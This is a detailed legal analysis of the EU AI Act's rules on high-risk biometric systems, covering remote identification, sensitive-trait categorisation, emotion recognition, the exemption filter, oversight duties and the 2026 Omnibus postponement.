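# High-risk biometric AI systems under point 1 of Annex III of the EU AI Act

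## What point 1 covers and what high-risk status requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 5 prohibits a few practices. Article 6 creates a larger class of high-risk systems, which may go on the market only if they meet certain requirements. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU product law already subjects to outside checks. Others are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, from schools to the courts. Biometrics is point 1 of Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Omnibus on AI, did not change point 1 but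 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027.

Point 1 covers three classes of system. Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification (RBI) systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. It excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity. Point 1(b) covers systems intended to infer sensitive or protected attributes, such as ethnic origin, from biometric data and sort people by them. Point 1(c) covers systems intended for emotion recognition, which identify or infer a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Point 1 applies to all three only insofar as other law permits their use, so being listed does not make a system lawful.

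The fullest official reading of these provisions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out for consultation on the European Commission's website on 19 May 2026. The draft binds nobody. As the European Commission notes in its introduction, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. Its worked examples matter all the same, since providers and national authorities have little else to go on. (A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses it.)

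### What counts as biometric data

Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Omnibus left this definition unchanged. Faces and fingerprints are the obvious examples. The European Commission adds iris patterns, hand vein geometry, DNA and odour. It also lists gait, voice, signatures, keystrokes, eye movements, heartbeats and electrical activity in the brain as behavioural traits.

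The draft's contrasting examples are more useful than its list for understanding what counts as biometric data. A system that tracks a man by his gait uses biometric data, but one that tracks him by his red scarf does not. Systems that read number plates do not use biometric data either, nor do supermarket cameras that only recognise products going into a basket. Software that infers a typist's mood from keystroke rhythm uses biometric data, but software that infers it from the words typed does not, even if both produce the same result for the same person. Data about the dead do not count as biometric data, so a system that compares DNA from a corpse is outside point 1.

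The dividing line therefore depends on the system's input, regardless of how the system affects the person. Someone tracked across a city by the colour of their jacket may feel just as watched as someone tracked by their face. The line is also inconsistent in places. In one example, the Commission treats height and frame, in combination with face and gait, as biometric identifiers. In another, it treats tracking by clothing colour and "body outline" as involving no biometric data. The difference is presumably whether the system extracts a template that could single out one person, but that test fits badly with the Act's definition of biometric data, which, unlike the one in EU data protection law, does not require that the data identify anyone.

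### Banned, listed or filtered out

Before classifying a system, a provider has to check whether Article 5 bans the practice. Three of its bans cover practices closely related to those in point 1: emotion recognition at work and in education, categorisation by certain sensitive traits, and live remote biometric identification (RBI) by police in public places. If a ban applies, classification no longer matters. According to the European Commission, a system that falls under an exception to a ban will in most cases be high-risk.

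The next question is whether point 1 lists the system's use. That depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. In the European Commission's reading, a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, counts as intended for those uses too, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the marketing promotes it. A deployer can also take on the provider's obligations under Article 25, for example by buying an ordinary video analytics tool and repurposing it for emotion recognition.

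Having a human in the loop does not affect classification at this stage, because it does not change the system's purpose. Splitting a system into harmless-looking modules does not affect classification either. The European Commission would assess the modules together as one system, and it takes the same approach to AI agents that act together towards a listed purpose.

A listed system can still escape through the filter in Article 6(3). The provider may treat it as not high-risk if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

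- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data or spotting duplicate files.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished draft.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. The standard example is a tool that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
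- It performs a preparatory task for a later assessment, such as indexing or searching documents.

All four conditions are meant for systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission wants the filter read narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. A tool that ranks files or labels them "useful" and "less useful" does too much to count as procedural. But if a system meets one of the conditions, the provider does not have to show separately that it is harmless or weigh the remaining risk.

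A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling here means, as in the GDPR (the EU's general data protection law), automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as health, behaviour, reliability, location or movements. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for deviations from a firm's past recruitment decisions. The tool might have met the third condition, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

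Few emotion recognition systems can pass the filter, because they generally meet the definition of profiling. The processing is automated because the system is an AI system, and the data are personal because biometric data are personal data by definition. Profiling also requires that the system evaluate a personal aspect of someone. The usual examples of such aspects do not include emotions, but they are only examples, and a finding that a caller is angry is hard to describe as anything except an assessment of the caller. Categorisation under point 1(b) faces the same difficulty. The Commission accepts that simply classifying people by age, sex or height need not be profiling. However, point 1(b) requires that the system *infer* a sensitive attribute, and inferring someone's ethnic origin or state of health from their face or walk is close to the core of what profiling means. The draft treats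 these systems as high-risk in so far as the filter does not apply, so an exemption remains possible in principle, but it gives no example of a system that passes.

The profiling bar may miss some RBI systems, because putting a name to a face does not by itself evaluate anything about the person. It is unlikely to miss systems that track people, since location and movements are among the aspects listed in the definition of profiling. Even RBI systems that do not profile people would have difficulty meeting the conditions for exemption. An officer or guard usually acts on the match itself, so it is difficult to call the match preparatory.

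### Who checks the provider's judgement

The obvious objection to the filter is that providers apply it to their own products without needing an authority's prior approval. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk avoids the whole chapter of high-risk duties, and so do its customers.

The Act includes three safeguards against misclassification. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must document its assessment. The European Commission expects this document to explain the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. Under Article 80, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, may re-examine the classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that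 misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

All of this happens after the provider has decided that its system is not high-risk, and Article 80 helps only if an authority has some reason to investigate. Registration matters because it lets journalists, rivals and prospective customers learn that a provider has claimed the exemption. The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have abolished registration for exempted systems, but the final law keeps it. European Union legislators wrote in recital 22 that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they shortened the entry. They deleted point 7 (a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk) and point 9 (a list of the member states where it was available) from section B of Annex VIII of the 2024 text.

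The public entry therefore still gives the condition on which the provider relies, but no longer summarises the reasons. Only authorities can now see those reasons, by demanding the full assessment. Removing the summary seems to lose more than it saves. Providers must write the longer assessment anyway, so summarising it took little extra work, and the summary was the only part of the entry that a sceptical reader could have tested.

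Article 49(4) requires point 1 systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control to be registered in a secure, non-public section of the database. The entries are shorter, and only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can read them. Some secrecy has a reason, since a public entry might help suspects avoid detection. But a wrong match in these uses can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, and outside scrutiny will depend almost entirely on these authorities.

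Under Article 2(3), reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who carries out the activity. A private contractor working for an intelligence service can therefore be exempt, as can the service itself. The exclusivity requirement limits this exemption. The European Commission considers that the rules on police use of remote biometric identification (RBI) can also apply to intelligence operations if those operations serve law enforcement and not purely national security.

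### The duties and the outside assessment

A system that stays in the high-risk class must meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's lifetime, use training and test data of adequate quality, keep technical documentation and logs, give deployers usable instructions, design the system so that humans can oversee it, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Deployers must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

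For point 1 systems, Article 27 also requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. A city council would need one for a high-risk emotion recognition system, but a shopping centre using the same system normally would not. The European Union has since reduced the work by letting deployers reuse or cross-refer to the data protection impact assessment that other laws often require.

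The Omnibus also changed the rule on using sensitive data to address bias, which matters a good deal for biometrics. To find out whether a face recognition system fails more often for one ethnic group, a developer needs to know the ethnicity of the people in the test set, which is sensitive data with special protection under the GDPR. A new Article 4a replaces the old provision and lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. They must keep the data secure, share it with no one else and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, now have the same permission under the same safeguards.

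Point 1 differs from the rest of Annex III mainly in its conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that its system meets the requirements. In the other seven areas, the provider assesses its own system. For biometrics, Article 43(1) allows this only if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a system that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Common specifications are a fallback that the Commission can adopt itself. A provider that has applied neither, or has applied a standard only in part, must use a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will put the system into service, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

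European Union legislators drew up codes for the kinds of AI system a notified body may assess. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only those in point 1 needed codes, and each of the three classes in point 1 has its own.

The Omnibus makes two further changes to who assesses these systems. First, if a point 1 system is also covered by certain EU product laws, the provider follows the procedure in the product law. This could well apply to the Commission's own example under point 1(b), a system that infers disease from a patient's gait, which would probably be a medical device. Second, where one company makes both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, supervision generally passes to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm. The AI Office also becomes responsible for any outside assessment before launch, which it must entrust to notified bodies. A chatbot maker that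 uses its own model to recognize emotions in a companion app's voice calls might therefore be supervised by the AI Office instead of a national authority.

Providers of biometric systems can thus assess their own systems only if standards are available, and the standards are late. The European Union gave their "delayed preparation" as a main reason for the Omnibus in July 2026, together with delays in setting up national authorities and the framework for conformity assessment. Without standards, providers of most Annex III systems must interpret the Act's text themselves, while every provider of a biometric system needs an outside assessor. If the standards are still missing when the rules start to apply, biometric providers could have to queue for however many notified bodies exist by then.

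### The postponement and the dispute over it

Under the original Act, the rules for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk under product law have until 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The postponement does not affect the bans in Article 5 that border on point 1, which have applied since 2 February 2025.

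How the rules treat systems already in use may matter more than the date they start to apply. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market or in service before that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union made clear in recital 39 that this exemption covers a whole type and model. A provider that lawfully placed one unit on the market before that date can therefore keep selling units of the same design without new certification.

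A company that launches an emotion recognition tool for call centres in November 2027 could still sell it unchanged in 2032 without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. It is hard to predict how often this will happen, because biometric software tends to change often and a retrained model may at some point amount to a significant change of design, a term on which the Omnibus gives little guidance. Still, the rule rewards providers for launching early and then leaving the design alone, which is an odd incentive in a field where older systems may well be less accurate.

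Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Separate rules apply to the EU's own large-scale IT systems, which include the databases that police and border guards search. According to the European Commission, AI components of those systems that are in place before 2 August 2027 must comply by the end of 2030.

Legislators defended the delay by arguing that, without standards, guidance or working authorities, compliance would cost far more than anyone had planned, and that the burden had already proved "heavier than expected". The Omnibus also partly addresses the complaint that the high-risk rules are too demanding by letting small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation and a simpler quality management system. According to the recitals, none of this reduces the level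 of protection.

Rights groups and data protection authorities objected to the Omnibus, and on point 1 the assurance is hard to accept as it stands. For another sixteen months, providers can put lawful RBI or emotion recognition systems on the market without meeting the risk management, data quality and oversight duties, and some of those systems will remain exempt afterwards. Missing standards are also a weaker reason for delay in biometrics than in the other areas, because Article 43(1) already requires the provider to go to a notified body when standards are absent. The better defence of the delay is that the notified bodies were not ready either. The Commission and the member states failed to prepare, and much of the resulting harm falls on the people these systems scan.

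## Remote identification and the exclusion of verification

The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* of the AI Act defines remote biometric identification (RBI) by three elements: the purpose of identifying people, the lack of their active involvement, and comparison with a reference database. Whether a system falls under point 1(a) depends on these elements. The definition also includes the phrase "typically at a distance", so distance is usual but not required. Most hard cases concern active involvement, which the Act does not define.

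### Identity and the reference database

Thermal cameras that count train passengers or spot trespassers on a railway line detect that somebody is there but not who it is, so they do not count as remote biometric identification. Tracking can qualify as identification. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of matching a fugitive's stored gait profile against footage from nearby transport hubs. Identification does not require finding a name, since learning that an unknown man's face is already on file is enough.

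The Commission's draft is inconsistent about whether software that links crimes to each other performs identification. Paragraph 132 says that establishing links between criminal cases from biometric samples is not identification. But paragraph 149 gives an example of identification in which police compare a burglar's face with biometric traces from other crime scenes to see whether the same person was involved. A company that sells such software could cite the draft for either position.

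Almost anything can serve as the reference database, including a police fingerprint system, a private company's voice recordings, pictures indexed from the open internet, or even a single photograph of one suspect. The search does not have to involve a public place, so a system that identifies a burglar from a camera on private property is in scope, as is one that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive.

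Software that helps police reconstruct events at a crime scene is out of scope, even if it groups footage by face, provided that it uses only material linked to the scene and matches nobody against an outside database. This is a generous exclusion, since the software may still compare the faces of everyone who happened to be there. It ends once investigators take a face from the footage and look for it on other cameras along the escape route. (Searching footage by hair colour or height is categorisation, not RBI.)

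### Verification, and identification that is not remote

Article 3(36) defines biometric verification as an automated one-to-one check of someone's identity against biometric data provided earlier. Examples include unlocking a phone with a fingerprint and comparing a traveller's face with the picture in their passport chip. Point 1(a) excludes such systems if their sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. According to Recital 17, they probably have a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with systems that may process the data of large numbers of people without their active involvement.

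A system that identifies people can also fall outside point 1(a) because it does not do so remotely. Whether identification is remote depends on what the person being identified does, not on how many records the system searches.

The European Commission's draft conflates these two grounds. Paragraph 136 describes verification as one-to-one, but paragraph 138 illustrates the exclusion of verification with a face scanner at a power plant, which compares each arrival with everyone allowed to enter, and labels the comparison "one-to-many". People at the gate claim only to be on the list of those allowed in, not to be a particular person on it.

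Recital 17 gives the Commission some support, because it also mentions confirming identity for the sole purpose of access to a service, a device or premises. But a recital cannot override the one-to-one definition in the article. The sounder reason for excluding the power plant gate is that workers knowingly step up to the camera. The choice of reason matters because a ceiling camera that opens doors as staff walk past would be outside point 1(a) if any access check counts as verification, but probably inside it if the test is active involvement.

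### Gates, squares and police cells

The Commission's test for active involvement is fairly demanding. People must take part, for example by consciously presenting themselves to a sensor installed in a way that encourages participation, and telling them about the system is not enough. An unconscious suspect does not take part, nor does someone whose fingerprint police lift from a crime scene. Body cameras that film a demonstration with hundreds of participants are also remote.

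The draft's examples apply the test more loosely:

| System | What it searches | Within point 1(a)? |
|---|---|---|
| Passport gate with an added search | A criminal database | Yes |
| Surveillance cameras on a metro's walls or ceilings | A reference database | Yes |
| Face scanner at a stadium entrance | A list of banned spectators | No |
| Face scanner at the entrance to a fenced-off city square | A terrorism watchlist | No |
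| Comparison of a photograph taken in police custody | A database of biometric templates | No |

All three systems marked "No" search a list for a match, so none of them performs verification. The Commission excludes them from remote identification because the person is actively involved. The football fan has to step in front of the camera to get in, and the visitor to the square has seen notices and stands in a marked zone facing the scanner.

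It is hard to square this with the passport gate. A traveller at an automated gate also stands still and faces a sensor, yet the Commission calls the added criminal search RBI. Perhaps the difference is that the traveller agrees to a passport check and does not know about the other search. But then a sign at the airport might be enough to take the search out of point 1(a), which can hardly be the intention. (Point 7 of Annex III, on border control, might still cover it.)

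Even more oddly, the Commission finds active involvement in a custody photograph, which officers take as a standard part of processing an arrest. Elsewhere in the draft, in a passage about remote biometric identification, it lists samples "taken in custody with coercion" among the material for initial identification. These statements can both be right if a routine photograph involves participation and a forced sample does not, but someone under arrest has little choice about either.

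The Commission also excludes a "smart corridor", in which cameras capture people's faces from several angles as they walk into a concert without stopping. It reasons that people who registered for the service take part actively. The cameras must also scan unregistered people, since security staff or automatic doors turn them away. The Commission does not explain how those people take part.

The argument for the Commission's reading is that a gate scans only those who choose to approach it, whereas ceiling cameras scan everyone. This difference matters less if the event in the square is a political rally, because people can refuse the scan only by staying away. The classification also matters beyond point 1(a), because the ban on live police use relies on the same definition of RBI. On the Commission's reading, a police watchlist check at the square would therefore escape the ban and its authorisation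 procedure as well as the high-risk duties.

### Why searching a list produces more false matches

The size of the list matters because each extra face adds another chance of a false match. Suppose a system makes one false match per million comparisons and checks 50,000 spectators at a stadium gate, none of them banned, against a list of 1,000 faces. It makes 50,000 × 1,000 = 50 million comparisons and produces about 50 false alerts. If 50,000 impostors each tried to pass a one-to-one check with someone else's passport, the system would make only 50,000 comparisons, and the expected number of false acceptances would be 0.05.

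These figures are assumed, and results from real systems vary more because operators can adjust the threshold for a match and some faces resemble many others. The thousandfold gap comes from the length of the list. If ten banned fans also attended and the system identified all of them, 50 of its 60 alerts would still be wrong.

The errors also affect different people. A false match in a passport check lets an impostor through, while a false match against a blacklist gets an innocent person stopped. The stadium gate poses this second risk in full, although the Commission places it outside point 1(a). Recital 17's reason for excluding verification therefore does not apply to the gate.

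Error rates also vary between demographic groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms, in which false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. The size of the gap depended heavily on the algorithm, and the results are now old. If the rate for one group were ten times the assumed rate, 50,000 innocent people from that group would set off about 500 alerts at the same gate. *Recital 32* in the European Commission's edition warns that technical inaccuracies in RBI can lead to biased results and discrimination. A provider whose gate is outside point 1(a) has no duty under the high-risk rules to test for such bias.

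### The ban on live police use

Article 5(1)(h) bans real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. If any of these conditions is missing, an RBI system is high-risk but not banned by this provision. For example, the ban does not cover a shop that uses ceiling cameras to compare its customers with a list of suspected thieves, provided it does so for its own purposes and not on behalf of the police. The shop's main legal obstacle is data protection law.

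"Real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by briefly delaying a live feed. The Act does not specify how long a delay must be before the use counts as "post", meaning remote biometric identification on material recorded earlier. "Publicly accessible" covers any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, such as a stadium but not a website, even if it is privately owned or requires a ticket.

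Police may still use live RBI for three purposes: to search for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate or identify suspects in the serious crimes listed in Annex II. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. In urgent cases police may start first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours, according to the text of Article 5 reproduced by Prighter, a compliance firm. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Article 5's ban on live RBI covers only its use, so companies may still sell it to police, who can rarely use it lawfully. The neighbouring ban on biometric categorisation also covers sale.

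Critics considered the exceptions too wide. During negotiations on the Act, CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, warned that more police exemptions would make facial recognition "the rule and not the exception", as reported in Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, later described the result as only an "in-principle prohibition", according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*. The legislators responded by tying each exception to a stated purpose and an outside authorisation. How strict these limits are will depend on how often authorities refuse authorisation.

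### Two pairs of eyes

RBI systems must meet requirements beyond the general ones for high-risk systems. Under Article 12(3), their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 26*, deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

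Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule directly addresses false alerts. According to recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two may be the person operating the system, so the rule is less demanding than it sounds.

The bigger weakness is that Article 14(5) lets EU or national law waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A broadcaster that identifies politicians in its archive may need two people to confirm a match, while a police force that is about to arrest someone may need only one. The exception is not limited to emergencies, where officers' need to act quickly would be a fair reason for it.

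### Searching recorded footage

Article 26(10) governs police use of post-RBI. When police use it in an investigation to search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours of starting. They must request it from a court or from an administrative body whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. If the request is refused, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. In the European Commission's reading, they may keep lawfully obtained camera footage and the standard reference database.

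Other safeguards apply even where police need no authorisation, as in a search for a missing child. Police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. They must document each use in the police file and report annually to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. Member states may pass stricter laws.

The main dispute is whether identifying people in recorded footage should be subject to looser rules than identifying them live. In a 2023 guide, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, argued for a ban on both live and post remote biometric identification (RBI) in all publicly accessible places. Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally* reports that EDRi objected because the system scans every passer-by even when police are looking for only one person. The legislators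 replied in *Recital 95*, in the European Commission's edition, that post-RBI must be targeted and must not lead to indiscriminate surveillance or become a way around the limits on live use.

Live identification carries a particular danger because officers may stop someone on the spot with little time to check the match. But a recorded archive lets police reconstruct where a person went over weeks or months, and people at a protest cannot know whether someone will search the footage later. Delaying identification mainly gives police time to correct mistakes, and EDRi seems right that it does little to reduce the intrusion.

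The bar on untargeted searches is the Act's main protection here, but its wording is loose. It forbids police from using post-RBI "without any link to a criminal offence", a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a missing person. One broken window at a demonstration might count as such a link. The Commission reads the bar more strictly, as requiring a link between a *specific person* and the offence. For example, it considers it unlawful for police to scan everyone in footage of a demonstration without having identified a suspect. The Commission's reading is better, but a court could disagree.

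### Initial identification and the Hungarian test

Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", provided that they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. According to the Commission, initial identification means finding out who someone is, for example by comparing the face of an attacker caught on camera with police records. It treats finding out where a suspect is as a targeted search, which needs authorisation.

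The objection to the exemption is that it leaves the technology's most intrusive use, putting a name to a stranger's face, to the police alone. The Commission replies that the system must still meet the high-risk requirements and that the suspicion must rest on verifiable facts. The exemption also has a practical justification, since police who have only a face may have few other leads. But the Commission stretches the exemption in one of its examples, in which an airport uses pictures from social media to search its cameras for the location of a person whom police are already looking for. The search is plainly meant to find where the person is, yet the Commission treats it as initial identification until the first match.

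In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition for all petty offences, including attending a banned assembly. The same package made it possible to ban Pride marches. Liberties, a network of European civil liberties groups, argued that the law breached the AI Act. The argument is strong if police identify marchers live, because attending a banned march is not among the serious crimes in Annex II and none of the other exceptions fits.

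The answer is less clear if police film the march and run facial recognition on the footage later. Where attendance is itself the offence, police can argue that everyone in the footage is a potential suspect and that the footage is the objective evidence. The exemption for initial identification could then cover the whole crowd. One objection is that a petty offence is not a "criminal offence" within the meaning of Article 26(10), so the search would lack the required link. Another is that identifying thousands of peaceful marchers cannot be "strictly necessary", as Article 26(10) requires of each use.

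Neither reply helps yet, because Article 26(10) is among the rules postponed to December 2027. For police systems already in service by then and not significantly redesigned, the transitional rules appear to delay it until August 2030. Only the ban on live use already applies, so until the other rules take effect, a challenge under the AI Act to a system like Hungary's would have to show that the identification happens in real time.

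## Sorting people by sensitive traits and reading their emotions

An AI system can fall under point 1 without identifying anyone. Article 3(40) defines a biometric categorisation system as one whose purpose is to assign people to specific categories based on their biometric data. Point 1(b) covers only systems that sort people by a sensitive or protected trait inferred from that data. The European Commission gives the example of software that records how patients walk, infers signs of disease from their gait and assigns each patient to a category such as early or advanced stage.

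Sorting people by clothes, accessories or social media activity does not count as biometric categorisation. The Commission's list of accessories includes crosses, so using a camera to pick out Christians by the crosses they wear does not count. The AI Act's ban on inferring religion does not cover this either, because it also applies only when biometric data is used.

The definition of biometric categorisation excludes a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. According to recital 16, the feature must be unusable without the main service and must not be a means of avoiding the Act's rules. Its examples are filters that let shoppers preview a product on their own face and filters that let social network users alter their pictures.

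In *Public Consultation of the European Commission on High-Risk AI Systems* (2025), vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations, asked the Commission to treat these filters as high-risk if they analyse a face to recommend cosmetics. The exception probably covers the preview itself, but showing someone a lipstick does not seem to require a lasting marketing profile of their face. Even without the exception, a filter would fall under point 1(b) only if it also inferred a sensitive trait. Diagnosing a skin condition might involve such an inference, but measuring the shape of a mouth would not.

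### What the ban leaves over

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise people individually, on the basis of biometric data, to infer certain traits. The Commission takes the full set of sensitive traits from Article 9(1) of the GDPR and considers that point 1(b) mainly covers those the ban does not name.

| Trait in Article 9(1) GDPR | Status when a system infers it from biometric data |
|---|---|
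| Racial origin | Banned |
| Political opinions | Banned |
| Religious or philosophical beliefs | Banned |
| Trade union membership | Banned |
| Sex life or sexual orientation | Banned |
| Ethnic origin | High-risk |
| Genetic data | High-risk |
| Health | High-risk |

(Article 9(1) also lists biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, but that is hardly a trait by which to sort people.)

The ban leaves somewhat more systems in the high-risk category than the table shows. It does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement. A police tool that sorts images by apparent race could therefore be lawful under the Act and high-risk under point 1(b).

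The line between race and ethnic origin is the weakest part of the scheme. In the Commission's example, a system uses airport cameras to capture travellers' faces and gait, infers traits such as ethnic origin, and uses them to build passenger profiles or support "targeted operational measures". The Commission calls this system high-risk, but it would be banned if the provider labelled the same output "race".

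Race and ethnic origin differ in law. In its *CHEZ* judgment of 2015, the Court of Justice linked ethnicity to shared nationality, religion, language, culture and traditions. A camera records skin colour and the shape of a face, which are what people usually mean by race, but none of the traits the Court listed. A system said to infer ethnic origin from a face is therefore probably inferring race. The Commission does not explain how a market surveillance authority should tell the two apart. The airport's use of aggregated profiles does not solve the problem, because the system first assigns each traveller to a category.

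Voice analysis gives a stronger reason to keep the distinction between race and ethnicity. The European Commission's web page *Biometrics* gives the example of a tool that analyses an asylum seeker's dialect to infer their country and region of origin. Language is part of ethnicity in the Court's sense, and the tool can do this without inferring race. The Commission says only that the tool does not identify anyone, and refers readers to its passages on point 1(b) and on migration without settling the matter there.

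### "Sensitive or protected"

The Commission reads point 1(b) as excluding age and gender, because Article 9(1) lists neither. Three of its examples are therefore not high-risk under that point: border cameras that estimate travellers' age and gender, a website that guesses a customer's gender from their typing to personalise advertising, and age checks that keep minors away from gambling or tobacco. The border system could still be high-risk under point 7 if it helps assess the risk a traveller poses. The law firm Hogan Lovells found "few surprises" here.

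Annex III is less clear than that suggests. It refers to "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics", and lawyers normally use "protected characteristics" for the grounds on which the law forbids discrimination. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes sex, age and disability among those grounds. If "protected" covers only the attributes listed in Article 9(1), it adds nothing to "sensitive". The Commission drops "or protected" when it restates the rule in paragraph 169, but it also gives non-discrimination as one of its reasons for regulating these systems, which is hard to reconcile with leaving out sex.

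The Commission's best argument is recital 54, which describes these systems as sorting people by "sensitive attributes or characteristics protected under Article 9(1)" of the GDPR. A recital can settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, and this one addresses the disputed phrase. The legislators also knew that software sorts people by sex and age, since recital 16 mentions both as possible categories, and they could have named them in point 1(b). The narrow reading would probably win in court, though the broader one is defensible.

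The digital rights group CDT Europe wants more biometric categorisation systems in the high-risk class, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, which summarises the group's response to the consultation. vzbv had already argued for including age checks on minors, because they grant or deny access to services and some may infer maturity from emotions. This is a policy argument about consequences, and it does not show that age is "protected". But leaving age checks out does have consequences, because a provider whose check keeps turning away young-looking adults has no duty under the high-risk rules to test it for accuracy or bias.

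Groups working on gender object to software inferring it at all. In 2021 Access Now, a digital rights organisation, and All Out, which campaigns for LGBT+ rights, called for an EU ban on automated gender recognition. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested five commercial services on Instagram portraits whose subjects had stated their own gender. The services were consistently less accurate for transgender people, and none could classify non-binary people. The products have since changed, but a system with only two labels will misclassify anyone who fits neither.

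Disability is partly covered, because the GDPR's recitals count information about a disability as health data. A system that recognises disabled people by their gait would fall under point 1(b), though one that recognises them by a white cane presumably would not.

### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data. According to the European Commission, a system identifies an emotion when it matches a face or voice against an emotion programmed in advance, and infers one when it has learned from data how to detect emotions. The Commission also interprets "emotions" broadly, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by saying that its product detects an angry "attitude".

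Recital 18 excludes from emotion recognition both physical states, such as pain and fatigue, and the mere detection of obvious expressions, gestures or movements. The second exclusion covers a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile, but it no longer applies if the broadcaster uses the smiles to infer whether they are happy.

At that point the broadcaster's system would also fall under Article 5(1)(f), because the newsreaders are at work. That provision bans AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A system that qualifies for this exception is high-risk instead of banned. Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation* reports that Privacy International, Amnesty International and others expect companies to pass off emotion recognition as health and safety tools to escape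 the ban.

The concern is reasonable, since an employer could describe almost any stress monitor as a safety measure. But the most obvious safety tools, such as alarms for tired pilots, don't need the exception because they do not recognise emotions. Authorities could therefore read it narrowly without losing much. In a submission to the Commission, Liberties (2025) asked it to confirm that listing a technology as high-risk does not weaken the bans. The Commission's draft in effect confirms this by putting the bans first.

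Outside work and education, most emotion recognition is high-risk. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, adopted in July 2026, treat all emotion recognition systems as high-risk unless they are banned, without mentioning the filter.

### From drowsy drivers to police cameras

In two of the Commission's examples, a system tracks a person's posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze. A video game that does this to measure players' excitement or frustration is high-risk, while a car that does it to detect a driver falling asleep is not, only because the two systems infer different things. A carmaker that later used its cameras to detect road rage would need to treat the new function as emotion recognition.

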